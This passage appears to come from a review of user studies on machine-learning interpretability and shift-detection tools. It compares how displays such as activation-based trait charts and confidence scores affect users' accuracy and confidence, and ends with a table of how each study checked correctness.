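The biography task is a mild test of OOD text, because short and long biographies came from the same source. Liu and colleagues also used a simple word-based classifier, and their participants worked for about 12 minutes with interactive help and 7 without. The results show that adding controls isn't enough to produce a benefit, though they don't rule one out for a developer who spends days with a tool.

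### When people feel sure

A display can change how much people trust a model without helping them judge it more accurately. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) describes an online study in which people saw a confidence score based on how far an input had shifted from the training data. They trusted predictions with low scores less and were less willing to make medical decisions based on them. This caution is useful only if the model makes more errors on those inputs, which an OOD score doesn't guarantee.

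Questionnaires about a tool have a similar weakness. The questionnaire for *CLEAR* (2025), a tool for analysing language models' errors, has users rate whether the tool gives them confidence in their understanding of the model. Users could give a high rating even if they misunderstood the model.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied both accuracy and user confidence in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*. They had 246 people rate a chatbot on six traits, such as empathy and toxicity, before and after a ten-minute conversation. One group saw no display of the chatbot's traits, another saw a fixed chart, and a third saw a chart that changed after every message.

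The charts used the language model's activations. For each trait, the researchers subtracted the model's average activations when it showed the opposite trait from those when it showed the trait itself. The result is a direction, and the chatbot's score depends on how far its current activations point that way. They then compared people's ratings with these scores, both on a scale from −1 to 1:

error = √(average of (rating − score)² over the six traits)

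Someone who is off by 0.3 on every trait has an error of 0.3. People with either chart had errors about 0.36 standard deviations smaller than people without one, and the changing chart worked better than the fixed one. The charts also made people less overconfident about how well they could predict the chatbot's behaviour. Apparently, a tool can help people partly by showing them how much they had misjudged. In the DeepLens study, by contrast, the better tool raised users' confidence.

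The study measured accuracy against the same scores used to make the charts, so people could reduce their error by copying what they saw. Independent readers' ratings of the conversations would be a better test. People also rated their confidence only before and after the whole study, so the ratings can't show whether they were most confident about the traits they judged most accurately.

Stringham and colleagues measured the effect of their lessons about a language model more independently, by comparing people's choices about when to use the model with whether it got each question right. These choices improved by 0.88 standard deviations after the lessons, which is a large gain. But the participants saw the same 20 questions before and after, and there was no untaught group, so familiarity with the questions may explain some of the gain. An earlier study used similar lessons but measured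 how accurately people answered questions with the model's help. It found no improvement, perhaps because someone can know that a model is unreliable and still not know the answer.

### How the studies compare

The table compares the main studies on the three questions.

| Study | How researchers checked correctness | User confidence against correctness | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLens | Scored reported types against the data's known contents | Group averages only | Same detector and lists, no clusters or highlights |
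| Johnson and colleagues | Measured accuracy on further photographs | Not compared | Random errors in the same display |
| Olson and colleagues | Compared answers with planted shifts | Not compared | Other versions of the same tool |
| *ESCAPE* | Compared answers with planted associations | Not compared | Much simpler display |
| Liu and colleagues | Compared decisions with true labels | Not compared | No help, or help without interaction |
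| Karny and colleagues | Compared ratings with scores behind the charts | Group changes only | No chart, or a fixed chart |
| Stringham and colleagues | Checked the model's actual answers | Not compared | Same people before teaching |

Planted shifts make answers easy to score, but a developer with a deployed classifier has no known shifts to check answers against. The developer could use a method similar to that of Johnson and colleagues, which is to write down a suspected problem, collect more examples that fit it and measure the classifier's accuracy on them. With new text, someone would have to label those examples first, but labeling 40 texts is still much less work than retraining a classifier to fix a problem it doesn't have.

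Participants in these studies did not rate their confidence in each finding separately, and developers would need these ratings to decide which findings to check first. A future study could ask people how likely each reported type is to be real. If only 45% of the types rated 80% likely were real, people would be overconfident by 35 percentage points. If 80% were real, a developer could reasonably start with the findings that colleagues felt surest about.
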